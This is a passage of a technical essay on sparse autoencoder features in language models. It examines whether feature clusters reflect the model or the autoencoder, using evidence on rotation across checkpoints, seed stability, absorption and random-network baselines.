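where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is $R=UV^T$, where $U\Sigma V^T$ is the singular value decomposition of $A_2^TA_1$.

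McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this to layer 3 of Pythia-70M at steps 3,000 and 143,000. The test was how well an SAE from one checkpoint could reconstruct activations from the other, measured by explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}{\sum\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|^2}$$

The SAE scored 0.907 on activations from its own checkpoint and −0.86 on activations from the other checkpoint, where its squared error was 1.86 times that of always predicting the mean activation. After alignment, the score on the other checkpoint rose to 0.73.

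This suggests that much of the change was a shared rotation, which would leave clusters intact. But the result covers only one layer, one random seed and one pair of checkpoints. In a forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls it the "most dubious part of the experiment". The earlier checkpoint also comes after step 1,000, so the comparison misses the period when directions seem to change most.

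Explained variance is also a weak test of whether features have kept their relations. McCann trained another, much smaller model on sequences of brackets. SAEs for this model explained 94–98% of the variance in random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as its activations, although such vectors have no sparse features. A rotation that only lined up the axes of greatest variance could therefore produce a high score. Comparing when each feature is active would be a stricter test, but McCann did this only between models trained from different seeds. After rotation, the average correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

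The size of the rotation is uncertain too. McCann reports $\|R-I\|_F=16.81$, about half the value of 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. Since $\|R-I\|_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R$, the average cosine similarity between a direction and its rotated version is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,R}{d}=1-\frac{16.81^2}{2\times512}\approx0.72$$

which corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees. Even that may be too large, because the fit is arbitrary along directions in which activations barely vary. At the input to the bracket model, the rotation between two checkpoints was almost as large as a random one (10.4 compared with 11.3). Yet an SAE from one checkpoint explained at least 90% of the variance at the other without any rotation.

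A shared rotation doesn't fully explain how the output layer changes during training, so the relations between its token vectors must change too. He and colleagues took Pythia-1B's final activations at step 1,000 and tested how often they favoured the correct verb, such as "are" over "is". Accuracy was 80% with the output layer from step 1,000 and 92.5% with the finished model's output layer. It fell to 56.6% when they rotated the finished layer to match the earlier one as closely as possible. If the two layers had differed only by a rotation, this would have recovered the earlier layer and its 80% accuracy.

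### A conflict in the evidence for rotation

McCann's main experiment compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. The rotation that best aligned two models' activations was statistically indistinguishable from a random one. However, SAEs trained separately on those models had very similar decoder vectors. At intermediate layers, a feature's decoder vector and its closest match in another model's SAE had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. McCann concludes that the decoder directions agree between models and that the rotation affects only the encoders.

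This is hard to accept, because decoder vectors are directions in the model's activation space. If one model's space is a random rotation of another's, the decoder vectors should be rotated too. These SAEs had about 4,100 features in 512 dimensions. With that many random directions, the closest one to a given vector would typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with it.

Something other than the models' activations probably aligned the decoders. The SAEs may have started from the same random weights and moved little during training, which would be consistent with the small training set of about 65,000 activation vectors. If each decoder vector ended 17 degrees from its starting point, and the two SAEs moved in unrelated directions, the matching vectors would have a cosine similarity of about $0.956^2\approx0.91$. Repeating the comparison with a different random start for each SAE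 would show whether shared starting weights are the cause.

The conflict doesn't affect the Procrustes fit, which uses activations, not decoder vectors. But SAEs that share a starting point could make relative geometry look stable across checkpoints when it isn't.

### When relations between words settle

The most direct measurements of relative geometry during training are of word vectors. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, studied 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. At each checkpoint, they computed the distances between pairs of word vectors and correlated them with other measures, such as human ratings of word similarity. Their main distance measure compares the rank order of the coordinates, so rotating all the vectors together can change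 it. Cosine distance, which rotation does not affect, gave almost the same results for the human ratings.

In Pythia, the correlation with human ratings reached roughly its final level within the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. Individual vectors were still moving substantially after step 20,000. Much of this later movement therefore left the broad pattern of similarities in place.

Some relations changed later. Between step 20,000 and the end of training, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Distances also reflected word frequency more closely as training went on. Among the 1,000 most common words, only the top 100 lost all trace of their random starting arrangement. Rare chemistry terms could therefore join their cluster late or stay partly in their random starting positions.

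The finished model's distances correlated much better with ratings of how similar two words are, such as "car" and "truck" (0.56), than with ratings of how related they are, such as "car" and "road" (0.21). For GloVe, an older set of word vectors learned from co-occurrence counts, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.50. This suggests that distance depends more on whether words share contexts than on whether they appear together, at least for these vectors.

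Measurements of drift give a later date for stabilization. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) compared words' representations during Pythia's training with their final versions and found that the representations levelled off only after 100 billion tokens, or about 50,000 steps. The two studies used different vectors, but we would expect this gap if words' representations keep moving after most of their relations have settled. Relations may also fluctuate while the learning rate is high. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) found that OLMo checkpoints differed in semantic structure during that period and converged as the learning rate fell to zero.

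He and colleagues studied in more detail how relations form in the readout. Each training step pulls the correct token's row towards the current activation and pushes the other rows away, so many rows move in similar directions. The crosscoder's features describe these shared movements, each identifying a group of tokens that move together. To find when the readout reorganised, they combined six measures of change, including how far the features' directions rotated. They then shifted each measure in time at random to see how often the peaks would coincide by chance. The early peak in Pythia was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005 for the 160M and 1B models and 0.04 for 6.9B). OLMo-2-7B had a peak between steps 9,000 and 28,000, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12).

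Their word-category classifiers for Pythia-160M show that the relations between features changed in this period, as well as their directions. Median accuracy on unseen words rose from 50% (chance) to 87%, and 33 of the 35 categories made their largest gain between steps 128 and 1,000. Each checkpoint had its own classifier, so rotating all the rows together wouldn't have affected the results. The words in a category must have become easier to separate from other words.

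### Broad distinctions before fine ones

He and colleagues' categories are all about equally broad, so their results can't show whether science separates from law before biology separates from chemistry. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) predict this order in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They studied a linear network in which a matrix $W^1$ turns an item into a hidden vector and a second matrix $W^2$ turns that vector into predictions of the item's properties.

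They begin with the table of correlations between items and properties, and split it into separate distinctions by singular value decomposition:

$$\Sigma^{yx}=\sum_\alpha s_\alpha\,\mathbf{u}^\alpha\mathbf{v}^{\alpha T}$$

For distinction $\alpha$, the vector $\mathbf{v}^\alpha$ records where each item falls, $\mathbf{u}^\alpha$ records which properties go with it, and $s_\alpha$ is its strength in the data. If the weights start small, the network's own version of that strength grows as

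$$a_\alpha(t)=\frac{s_\alpha}{1+\big(s_\alpha/a_\alpha^0-1\big)\,e^{-2s_\alpha t/\tau}}$$

where $a_\alpha^0$ is the starting value and $\tau$ sets the time scale. The curve is S-shaped, and the time needed to learn a distinction is roughly proportional to $1/s_\alpha$. Stronger distinctions therefore come first. Saxe and colleagues show that when items are related by a family tree, the broader distinctions are also the stronger ones.

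In a variant of their example, the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All of them grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item also has one property of its own. If we use the table of properties directly as $\Sigma^{yx}$, what all four items share has a strength of $\sqrt7\approx2.65$, the distinction between animals and plants has a strength of $\sqrt3\approx1.73$, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1. If they all start at 0.001, they reach half their final strength after about 1.5, 2.2 and 3.5 units of $\tau$, in that order.

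Each item's hidden vector has the coordinate $\sqrt{a_\alpha(t)}\,v_i^\alpha$ for distinction $\alpha$, so we can also calculate how the cosine similarities change:

| Time (in units of $\tau$) | Canary and salmon | Canary and oak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| End of training | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

All four items first become similar, because the network has learned little except what they have in common. The plants then separate from the animals, which makes the animal cluster most distinct partway through training. The animal cluster loosens when the network learns to tell a canary from a salmon.

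The hidden coordinates are fixed only up to a rotation that depends on the initial weights. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, that rotation stays constant during training. The theory can therefore explain why separately trained models have rotated activation spaces, but not why one would rotate within a single run.

The order in which a network learns distinctions also depends on its depth and the data. A network with only one weight matrix would learn them all at about the same time, while a network with two learns the strongest distinction first, which may not be the broadest. Saxe and colleagues construct cases in which intermediate categories such as "bird" have an advantage over broader ones such as "animal". If text separated biology from chemistry more sharply than science from law, the network with two matrices would learn the finer distinction first.

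In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) extend the theory to models that predict the next word. Their version of the data table records which words ever follow each context. They trained a two-layer transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…", followed by the name of a suitable organism. By the 20th pass through the data, its predictions separated animals from plants. Narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, appeared between the 40th and 200th passes. The theory predicts this order, but the sentences had a clear hierarchy built in. The proof also assumes a squared-error loss rather than the loss language models use.

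SAE studies seem to find the opposite order. Xu and colleagues found that features for single tokens form before features for concepts, and *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) reports the same in a model trained on English and Japanese. But both studies classify features by the tokens that activate them, while the theory concerns the angles between representations. Separate features for "canary" and "salmon" could share an animal component long before the SAE has one feature that responds to both words. The two orders are therefore compatible, but nobody has tested this by measuring the angles between early token-level features.

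### Clusters that loosen

Relations that form early can also disappear. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on an artificial language with two colours and four shapes. Each of the eight combinations had its own label, and nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Even so, inputs that shared a colour or shape had similar representations early in training. After thousands more passes through the data, the larger models moved towards an arrangement in which all eight combinations were equally far apart.

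Training is expected to end in this arrangement if every input has exactly one correct label and training continues long enough. Most long contexts in a language model's training data also have only one recorded next word, because they appear only once. But pretraining doesn't repeat the same data thousands of times, so it may stop long before the model's clusters collapse. The effect was also strongest near the output, and shared attributes could remain visible in earlier layers.

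In real language models, researchers have measured how widely activations spread. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used the effective rank of the last token's activation vector over many texts. If $p_i$ is the share of variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

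which would be 10 if the variance were spread equally over ten axes. In OLMo and Pythia models, it fell sharply while the learning rate was warming up, then grew two- to threefold, and then generally fell again. A rotation doesn't change the shares of variance, so these phases are real changes in the relative geometry of activations.

A small linear model in the same study suggests a cause for the final contraction. The model separated frequent classes first and rare classes later, and it placed the rare ones largely along directions already in use. The contraction disappeared when all classes were equally frequent or when there were enough dimensions for every class. Clusters of rare words could therefore form during the contraction. Effective rank alone can't show this, because activations can spread out or contract while the same subjects stay close together.

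Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, came closer to measuring clusters. They collected 500 groups of 100 Wikipedia passages, where every passage in a group led up to the same ten-token phrase. As a Llama 3.2 1B model trained, cosine distances increased both within groups and between the groups' centres. We can't tell from this whether the groups became more distinct. In the canary example, both distances increase from time 1.5 onwards, but the gap between them first widens and then narrows. The passages in each group also shared a phrase and not only a subject, and the study measured activations instead of feature directions.

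### The measurement that would settle it

The direct test is to calculate cosine similarities within and between subjects at every checkpoint. If $\mathbf{d}_i^t$ is the centred, unit-length direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$, the gap between biology ($B$) and another subject ($S$) is

$$G_S(t)=\underset{i\neq j\,\in\,B}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathbf{d}_i^t\cdot\mathbf{d}_j^t\;-\;\underset{i\in B,\;k\in S}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\mathbf{d}_i^t\cdot\mathbf{d}_k^t$$

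A shared rotation leaves this number unchanged. Repeating the label-shuffling test at each checkpoint would show how large a gap to expect by chance. The gap should rise above that level if biology forms a cluster during training, and fall back if the cluster dissolves. If broad distinctions come first, the gap between biology and law should appear before the one between biology and chemistry.

Nobody seems to have published this measurement for SAE features. Crosscoders like those of Ge and colleagues already contain most of the information needed, so a researcher would only have to label the features by subject and calculate the cosines between them.

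The averages should leave out features whose decoder vectors are still too short to have a reliable direction. New features would then join the average as their vectors grow, which could change it even if the relations between existing features stayed the same, so a fixed set of features should be followed as well. The crosscoder's shared starting point could also make relations look too stable. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint, from different random starting weights, would check for this.

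## Whether the structure belongs to the model or to the autoencoder

Almost all the evidence for clusters comes from decoder vectors, which depend on how the SAE was trained as well as on the model. If two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn features that point in different directions, a claim about the model should still hold in both. For example, chemistry features could be closer on average to biology features than to law features in both SAEs, even if no chemistry feature has the same nearest neighbour in each.

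### How many features two SAEs share

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of one feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. They matched features between the two SAEs twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings matched it to the same feature and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

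Only 42% of the features were shared, and only 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings. For example, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, but the feature paired with it in another SAE responded to characters inside longer words. A cluster of law features could therefore contain different features in each SAE.

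These SAEs were trained on the same model, yet they agree much less than McCann reported for SAEs trained on different models. This makes it more likely that McCann's SAEs shared their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Similarities between Gemma Scope SAEs at different layers may partly reflect the shared seed, and agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

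Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the starting weights. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose decoder similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5% of them. Their matching criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder.

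The unstable features mostly responded to the form of words. Among features with reasonably accurate machine-written labels, the word "substring" appeared in the labels of 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones. Unstable features also contributed little to the reconstruction. Removing them did much less damage than removing stable features, even when four times as many were removed to allow for their lower frequency. Features for subjects such as chemistry may therefore be more reproducible than features overall, although Gerasimov and colleagues didn't sort features by subject.

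Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues mainly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $K$ largest strengths on each token. In SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, only 0.3% of features were unstable at a similar level of sparsity, but these SAEs explained less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89% for TopK).

### Whether more data helps

More training data makes features more reproducible, up to a point. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

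Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature and kept the number of training steps fixed. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
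|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs already preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that two SAEs have found the same features.

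In one example, the small SAE had a feature for medical topics such as cancer, and its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the paper's three example pairs, both features have the same number. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared initial weights. If so, the overlap between SAEs with different initial weights could be even lower.

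Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two SAEs will converge on the same features as data increases if four conditions hold. Both SAEs must minimise the same loss, the loss on the sample must approach the loss on all text, training must find the minimum, and every minimum must have the same features apart from their order. More data helps meet the second condition but can't make the fourth hold, which fails whenever different sets of directions reach the same minimum loss.

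### Stable subspaces with unstable directions

Two SAEs can learn features that span the same subspace but have entirely different directions. Suppose the activations for some concept are spread evenly in all directions in a plane. One SAE represents them with three features, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Every vector in the plane lies along one of these directions or between two of them, so the SAE can reconstruct it exactly by adding positive multiples of at most two features. Another SAE uses angles of 60, 180 and 300 degrees and does equally well.

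The closest match between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other has a cosine similarity of $\cos 60°=0.5$, so by the usual threshold they share no features. But in both SAEs, with vectors written in the coordinates of the plane,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathbf{d}_i\mathbf{d}_i^{T}=\tfrac32 I$$

which means that the features cover the plane equally in every direction. The average reconstruction error and sparsity penalty are also the same, so the starting weights determine which set an SAE learns.

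Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data in 32 dimensions. The data had 100 known features, 80 with generic directions and 20 in a single plane. Each training vector was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, but a learned feature in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another SAE.

In GPT-2, the subspace that best described one SAE's unstable features described those of other SAEs almost as well. Some overlap is expected by chance because the subspace is large. Its effective rank was about 450 to 500, or 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and two random 475-dimensional subspaces would each capture about 62% of the other's variance. Stable features had a higher effective rank, about 620, partly because there were about five times as many of them, and a larger set of vectors fills a space more evenly.

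Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors in one SAE. It worked about as well on other SAEs, so the unstable features do occupy a characteristic region. The artificial data show that a shared subspace is enough to make features unstable, but not that this causes every unstable feature in GPT-2.

For clusters, the consequence is that averages are more reliable than nearest neighbours. Suppose biology activations fill the x–y plane and chemistry activations fill the x–z plane, so that the two subjects share the x axis. Each of two SAEs has three evenly spaced features per subject, with angles measured from the x axis:

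| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Biology features | 0°, 120°, 240° | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Chemistry features | 30°, 150°, 270° | 60°, 180°, 300° |
| Highest biology–chemistry cosine | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Average squared cosine | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The highest cosine changes a lot because it depends on where each SAE happened to place its features. The average squared cosine depends only on the planes. For evenly spread features in subspaces of $p$ and $q$ dimensions, it equals

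$$\frac{\|U_B^{T}U_C\|_F^2}{p\,q}$$

where the columns of $U_B$ and $U_C$ are perpendicular unit axes for the two subspaces. The ordinary average cosine is zero in both SAEs, because positive and negative values cancel, so it would miss this kind of overlap. If an SAE places most of its features in one part of a plane, both averages can change too.

Random error in the directions makes clusters look looser but can't create them. Suppose each SAE learns $\mathbf{d}_i=c\,\mathbf{t}_i+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,\mathbf{u}_i$, where $\mathbf{t}_i$ is a direction in the model and $\mathbf{u}_i$ is an unrelated error. Two SAEs' versions of the same feature then have an average cosine similarity of $c^2$. Within one SAE, two features whose true cosine similarity is $\rho$ have an average of $c^2\rho$. If matched features in the two SAEs have a similarity of 0.7, related features within each SAE will therefore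 show, on average, only 70% of their true similarity. Errors could produce a false cluster only if the errors of several features pointed the same way.

### Stitching together SAEs of different sizes

The size of an SAE affects which features are available to form clusters. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs with between 768 and 98,304 features on GPT-2 Small. They then added features from the 1,536-feature SAE one at a time to the 768-feature SAE. The reconstruction error should fall if an added feature brings new information, and rise if the smaller SAE already represents that information, because it would then be counted twice.

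Cosine similarity predicted fairly well whether a feature reduced or increased the error. Of the 657 features with no match above 0.7 in the smaller SAE, 628 reduced the error, while 598 of the 879 with a match above 0.7 increased it. For example, a feature for the phrase "make sure" counted as new because its closest match had a similarity of only 0.35. A subject may therefore seem to have no cluster in a small SAE because most of its features are missing.

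The centre of a cluster may change less with SAE size than its members do. Bussmann and Leask's smallest SAE had one feature for weekdays, while an SAE with 49,152 features had separate ones for Monday, Tuesday and so on. The general feature seemed to lie close to the average of the separate ones. If this holds for other concepts, a cluster's average direction would be better for comparing SAEs of different sizes than the distances between its members.

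Larger SAEs can also create clusters by combining features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and shape, while a larger one might learn nine, such as "blue square" and "blue circle". If the six original directions are perpendicular, the small SAE shows no clusters. In the larger SAE, however,

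$$\cos(\text{blue square},\ \text{blue circle})=\frac{(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s})\cdot(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

where $\mathbf{b}$, $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the directions for blue, square and circle. Each combination now has four neighbours at 0.5, two of the same colour and two of the same shape. The model's activations haven't changed. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations, because reconstructing a blue square takes one feature of strength 1.41 instead of two of strength 1.

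### Breaking features into further features

To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder vectors of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector.

The meta-SAE broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The parts of a rugby feature included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

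Sharing these parts would explain why some features are close. Einstein's feature would be near those of other scientists because they share a scientist component, but it might also be near unrelated names that start with E. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, whereas the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random vector in 768 dimensions. A meta-SAE trained on random vectors would do somewhat better than that, but probably still far below 55%. The decoder vectors therefore have many components in common.

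We can't conclude that the model itself builds its representation of Einstein from these parts, because a meta-SAE is also an SAE, and the parts it finds may depend on its size and starting weights. The parts resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which makes them more credible but doesn't show that this size is the right one.

### How absorption distorts the cosine between parent and child

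The sparsity penalty also causes feature absorption, as in the earlier example of an animal feature that is inactive on mammals. Similarly, because the word "short" always starts with S, an SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with its "short" feature and leave its "starts with S" feature inactive on that word.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this case in a Gemma Scope SAE. The feature for "short" had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier used to detect words starting with S. This was about a fifth of the main S feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing the component along that direction from the "short" feature eliminated most of the feature's effect on the model's ability to name the first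 letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

They also reproduced it with four artificial, perpendicular features. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), the SAE learned the sum of the two as the child's direction and stopped activating the parent feature when the child was present.

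We can work out how much this changes the angles. Let the parent direction $\mathbf{p}$ and child direction $\mathbf{c}$ be perpendicular unit vectors, and suppose the SAE learns a child feature that points along $\mathbf{c}+\alpha\mathbf{p}$. Then

$$\cos(\text{child},\text{parent})=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}},\qquad \cos(\text{child},\text{sibling})=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}$$

where the sibling is another child that has absorbed the same parent to the same degree:

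| Amount of parent absorbed ($\alpha$) | Child and parent | Two siblings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

When $\alpha=1$, as in the artificial case, the child's direction turns 45 degrees towards the parent, and two siblings that were perpendicular become close neighbours. The "short" feature is closer to the second row because the content specific to "short" is much stronger than the information about its first letter.

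The same could happen with subjects. If biology and chemistry features both absorbed a general feature for scientific text, they would move closer together, while law features would stay where they were. This closeness would partly reflect the model, because its activations on biology and chemistry texts would both contain the scientific component. But the amount of closeness would depend on how the SAE had divided that component among its features. Comparing the model's average activations for texts on the three subjects would avoid the problem, because absorption doesn't change those activations.

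### The arrangements each type of SAE can detect

An SAE can also miss a concept because its encoder can't isolate the relevant activations. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of encoder builds in an assumption about how concepts are arranged.

In a ReLU SAE, a feature is active when $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b>0$, that is, on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs, which include those in Gemma Scope, give each feature its own activation threshold but still use flat boundaries. A single feature of either type can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates it from the others. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. No flat boundary has only the middle concept on one side, so no single ReLU feature can respond to that concept alone.

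In a TopK SAE, only the $K$ strongest features are active for each input, so each feature is active in a wedge-shaped region. This works when concepts lie at different angles. But $K$ is fixed, while some concepts have more dimensions than others. In tests on artificial data, TopK SAEs had high reconstruction errors on concepts with more than $K$ dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which a feature's strength depends on the distance between the activation and a learned point, and the number of active features can vary. In artificial data, SpaDE separated concepts that the other types had mixed together. It also did well on a small transformer trained on formal languages and on a vision model. The absence of a cluster in one type of SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, though these tests don't measure how often ordinary SAEs miss concepts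 in large language models.

Even when an SAE covers a concept, it may be hard to tell which of its features belong to that concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't reward keeping the parts of a multi-dimensional concept together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that these groups of features could be recovered from co-activation, but not reliably, partly because some features respond to several concepts.

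### What a random network already shows

Another way to separate the model's contribution from the SAE's is to train SAEs on a randomised network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token vectors at the input and output and randomised everything else. As a further control, they kept the trained model but replaced each token's vector with new random noise every time, so that a token had no consistent representation.

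A language model wrote a label for each SAE feature and then used the label to pick out the tokens on which the feature was active. In the larger models, the labels worked almost as well for random networks as for trained ones. With the noise inputs, they worked little better than chance. A cluster of features with sensible labels is therefore not enough to show that the model learned anything.

The features did differ in what they responded to. In the trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens. In the random networks, most features responded to one token or a few, and this didn't change with depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found another difference when they compared a randomly initialised GPT-2 with the trained model. SAEs trained from different starting weights shared few features on the random network but many on the trained one. This may be because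 GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and each SAE had only 16,384 features, so different SAEs could have learned features for different tokens or mixtures of them.

Heap and colleagues don't report angles between features, but we can work out some of what to expect. They point out that multiplying activations by a matrix $W$ preserves their form as a sum of features, with each direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ replaced by $W\mathbf{d}_i$. If the entries of $W$ are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rows, then

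$$\mathrm{E}\big[(W\mathbf{d}_i)\cdot(W\mathbf{d}_j)\big]=\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}_j$$

In a wide network, a random linear layer roughly preserves the angles between directions. The residual stream also carries the token vectors forward unchanged. If the trained token vectors for "enzyme" and "protein" are close, features for these words could still be close after many random layers. So a word-level cluster in the middle of a trained model may come entirely from the model's token vectors.

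If the token vectors are random too, words with similar meanings should be no closer at the input than other words. But attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens, mixes in vectors from earlier in the text even when its weights are random. Activations from the same passage would then share a component, and an SAE might turn this into features for recurring combinations of words. Some grouping by topic could therefore appear without the model having learned anything. Measuring the gap between biology–chemistry and biology–law similarities in both kinds of random network would show how strong this grouping is.

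### Checks for a claim about clusters

A claim that features for related subjects cluster in a model should pass these checks, in addition to the label-shuffling test:

- The difference between subjects appears in several SAEs with different random starting weights. The report of results gives its range across SAEs and doesn't rely on particular nearest neighbours.
- It appears in SAEs of at least two sizes and in both ReLU and TopK types, with enough features for each subject at every size.
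- It remains after the researcher removes broad parent directions, such as one for scientific text, from the decoder vectors. If it disappears, the shared parent explains the cluster, and the amount of absorption may determine how tight it looks.
- Average activations for texts on the same subjects show the same pattern without an SAE.
- It is larger than in a network with trained token vectors and random layers, if the claim is that the layers create the cluster. A fully random network provides the baseline for learning as a whole.
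- It doesn't depend on inactive features or on those that contribute almost nothing to the reconstruction.

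## What clustering, or its failure, says about a true feature basis

If a cluster of biology features passed all of these checks, related meanings would lie close together in the model itself, but the individual features might still not be the units the model computes with. Researchers often call those units true features, and have used feature geometry to make opposite arguments about them. One is that true features with related meanings would cluster, so SAE features that don't cluster can't be the true ones. The other is that the clusters we find show that even an accurate list of features leaves out part of what the model has learned.

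### Three versions of the claim

The claim that a model has true features combines three ideas that need separate evidence: existence, uniqueness and use. Existence means that the activations have some sparse description. In symbols, there is a matrix $D$ with $m$ unit-length columns such that every activation vector satisfies

$$\mathbf{x}\approx D\mathbf{f},\qquad\text{with at most } K \text{ of the } m \text{ entries of } \mathbf{f} \text{ nonzero}$$

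for some $K$ much smaller than $m$. Uniqueness means that any other $m$ directions that describe the activations equally well are the same directions in a different order. Use means that the model's weights write these directions and respond to the strengths in $\mathbf{f}$, and not to some other description of the same activations.

Existence is easy to satisfy if $m$ can be as large as you like. Lewis Smith notes in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a wide enough SAE could learn one feature for every data point. It would then reconstruct every activation exactly with one active feature per token. Its features would also cluster by meaning whenever the activations did. A set of features can therefore be sparse, accurate and clustered by meaning and still be only a list of data points.

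In the earlier example of a plane, the sparse description is not unique, because three evenly spaced features cover the plane equally well from any starting angle. Even when the sparse description is unique, the model may not use the features in it. Stefan Heimersheim gives an example in *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* Suppose researchers train a language model on text without Wikipedia, then train an SAE on the model's activations for text that includes it. The SAE will probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, because such a feature helps to compress the activations. But that syntax was absent from the model's training data, so training would not have led the model to set aside a direction for it.

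Heimersheim wants true features to be recognisable from the model's weights, without the data set. The proposed test mixes five real SAE features with five made-up ones that have similar properties, and a researcher must identify the real ones using only the weights and at most one prompt. A random guess has a 1 in 252 chance of getting all five right. The test is easy to pass on the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, because each feature's direction is a column of the weight matrix. In language models, moving activations along SAE features has an unusual effect on the output, but so does moving them along the SAE's reconstruction errors. It is unclear whether such effects would distinguish SAE features from another way of dividing up the same activations.

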